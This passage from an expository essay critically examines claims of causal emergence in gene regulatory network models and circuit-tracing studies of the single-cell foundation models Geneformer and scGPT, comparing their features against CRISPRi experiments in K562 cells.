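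Mitchell and Cheney also point out a large difference, which is that an autoencoder uses the same decoder each time, while an embryo has to build its decoder as it develops. Each new type of cell contains different proteins, which read different parts of the DNA, and the cell also repackages its DNA, which changes which parts are accessible. The analogy is a proposal for modelling development, and it gives biologists a way to think about genes whose effects are indirect and spread over many traits. But a resemblance between genomes and autoencoders is not evidence that features in a language model have any particular causal power.

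### Conditioning a gene network

Some researchers claim to have found emergent causes in gene regulation by measuring causal emergence in models of gene networks. In *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025) studied 29 networks that biologists had derived from experiments. They trained the models to associate two stimuli, much as Pavlov's dogs learned to associate a bell with food.

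In a gene network, a stimulus is a change in the amount of a molecule, and a response is a change in a gene's activity. *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds* suggests that stress, such as heat or a toxic chemical, can play the role of the food, because it produces a strong response without any training. The bell is a stimulus that at first has little or no effect.

Such a network can learn without changing its connections. Take a small model in which $U$ is the stress, $N$ is the neutral stimulus, $R$ is the response and $M$ is a gene that stays on once something has switched it on. All four are either 0 or 1, and the model has two rules for the next step:

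$$M' = M \text{ or } (U \text{ and } N), \qquad R' = U \text{ or } (N \text{ and } M)$$

| Stage | $U$ | $N$ | $M$ | Next $M$ | Next $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neutral stimulus before training | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both stimuli together | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| neutral stimulus after training | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The neutral stimulus now produces the response by itself, although the rules are the same as before. Only the state of $M$ has changed.

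Pigozzi and colleagues measured causal emergence before, during and after training. They describe it as the degree to which an integrated system is more than the sum of its parts. It rose with training, and the networks fell into five groups by how it responded. The groups didn't match the usual ways of classifying a network's structure and behaviour, but they did correlate with biological categories. Pigozzi and colleagues conclude that learning can strengthen the existence of an agent over and above its parts, and suggest that evolution favours this. (The journal published a correction to the paper in February 2026.)

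The small model shows how a number of this kind can rise without any new causal power. Suppose an experimenter sets $U$ and $N$ at random and asks how much information each carries about the next value of $R$. Before training, $M$ is 0, so $R$ simply copies $U$. After training, $M$ is 1, so $R$ comes on if either stimulus is present:

| | $U$ alone | $N$ alone | Sum of the two | $U$ and $N$ together | Excess over the sum |
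|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| after training | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits | 0.62 bits | 0.81 bits | 0.19 bits |

This is an illustration, not Pigozzi and colleagues' calculation. The excess after training is synergy, as in the example of two bits and their parity. The rules for $M$ and $R$ still determine every step.

The results for the 29 networks are interesting as a finding about learning because causal emergence might not have risen. They don't show that the network as a whole changed what its genes did, since the models' equations determine that. Because they come from models, they also don't establish whether living cells learn this way. A further result makes it unlikely that the extra emergence produces the learned response. *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models* (2025), a preprint, reports that particular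 stimuli can erase what a model has learned without changing its connections, while the gains in causal emergence remain. If the gain can outlast the learned response, it isn't enough to produce that response.

### Circuits in models of single cells

Geneformer and scGPT are models with language-model architectures, trained on data from cells instead of text. They take the activity of the genes in a single cell as input, with genes in place of words, and learn to predict parts of that activity from the rest. Sparse autoencoders find features in these models too, with labels such as "DNA repair". Experiments can therefore test the comparison between features and regulators by checking whether, when one feature affects another in the model, the corresponding genes affect each other in the cell.

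In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) traced such links by setting one feature to zero and recording how every feature in later layers changed. In the main experiment he did this for 120 features of Geneformer, using data from 200 cells of K562, a human leukaemia cell line. He counted a change as a link if it was consistent across cells and its average size was more than half a standard deviation, which gave 52,116 links.

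Many of the links seemed to reflect real biology. Of the links between labelled features, 53 per cent joined features that shared at least one category in databases of gene function. For example, removing a DNA repair feature lowered the activation of a feature for the response to DNA damage. Kendiukhov calls a link "inhibitory" when removing one feature lowers the other, and 80 per cent of the links were inhibitory in this sense. Biologists would call such a link activating, because when knocking out one gene lowers the activity of another, they conclude that the first gene activates the second.

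To compare the model with cells, Kendiukhov used a very large set of experiments in which other researchers had reduced the activity of one gene at a time in K562 cells and measured the rest. This technique is called CRISPRi. He took the ten leading genes of each feature, paired the genes of linked features, and checked 282,250 pairs:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| pairs in which the model and the cells agreed on the direction of the effect | 56.4% |
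| the same, for links found in both Geneformer and scGPT | 57.3% |
| correlation between the sizes of the effects | 0.038 |
| source genes whose predicted targets responded unusually often | 36 of 599 |

These are poor results. A correlation of 0.038 is close to zero. With the lenient threshold that Kendiukhov used, about 30 of the 599 genes would pass the last test by chance. Even the 56.4 per cent may overstate the model's accuracy. If the model predicted a fall in gene activity 80 per cent of the time, in line with the share of "inhibitory" links, and activity did fall in 60 per cent of the pairs, then predictions unrelated to the cells would be right $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 56$ per cent of the time.

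Kendiukhov concludes that the models have learned which genes tend to be active together, not which genes regulate which. Suppose gene $C$ activates both $A$ and $B$. A model can then predict $B$ from $A$, and it may well contain a feature for $A$ that affects a feature for $B$. Removing the first feature would change the second, so the causal claim about the model would be true. But reducing $A$ in a living cell would not change $B$. The test is crude because it replaces each feature with ten genes, and the models might contain regulatory knowledge that it did not detect. Establishing a regulatory link still requires an experiment on cells.

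Some of the apparent agreement with biology comes from the method. Kendiukhov recorded effects only in later layers, so every link he found had to run from an earlier layer to a later one. He nonetheless takes the direction of 300 links from DNA damage features to cell-cycle features to confirm that the model's layers follow the order of events in a cell. He also counts 499 feedback loops between biological processes. In each, a feature for one process affects a later feature for another, while elsewhere in the network a feature for the second process affects a later feature for the first, so these can't be loops like the one in the lac operon.

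The results also depended on the choice of autoencoder. When Kendiukhov switched to autoencoders trained on several tissues, with the same model and cells, the share of links between related features rose from 53 to 69 per cent. It stayed at 69 per cent when he kept these autoencoders and switched to cells from other tissues. He concludes that this kind of biological coherence comes from the set of features rather than the cells. Gene regulators differ in this respect, since a biologist would not expect the lac repressor to have different targets when studied with a different instrument.

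In a second study, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), Kendiukhov traced all 4,065 active features in one layer of Geneformer instead of a selection of well-labelled ones. Eight of the 20 features with the most links had no biological label, so the earlier selection would have left them out. When he removed two related features together, the effect was typically 74 per cent of the sum of their separate effects, and for three features it was 59 per cent. The combined effect exceeded the sum in only 7 of 5,000 cases. He takes this to show that the features are redundant and that the model has nothing like the conjunctive control found in cells, where several signals must be present at once.

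The figures don't support that reading. Suppose two regulators are present and their target is on:

| How the target depends on them | Effect of removing $A$ | Effect of removing $B$ | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| it needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the combined effect is half the sum of the separate effects. The lac operon works roughly like this, since losing either the lactose signal or CAP is enough to keep transcription low. In the second row, the combined effect is larger than the sum, as in the first experiments on MyoD and *Myf5*. We would therefore expect conjunctive control to produce combined effects smaller than the sum. Such effects are evidence against redundancy in which one part stands in for another, but they don't establish conjunctive control, because other arrangements could also produce them.

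The same study includes an experiment that resembles the one with MyoD. Kendiukhov selected 14 features that were more active in mature immune cells and amplified each of them while Geneformer processed data from immature cells. The three selected features in the last layer moved the model's predictions towards those for mature cells in every cell he tested, but most of those in earlier layers moved them away. Even at five times the normal value, the average shifts were only about 0.001 to 0.003 on a measure of similarity that runs from −1 to 1. Amplifying the features also changed only the model's predictions about cells, whereas MyoD changed the cells themselves.
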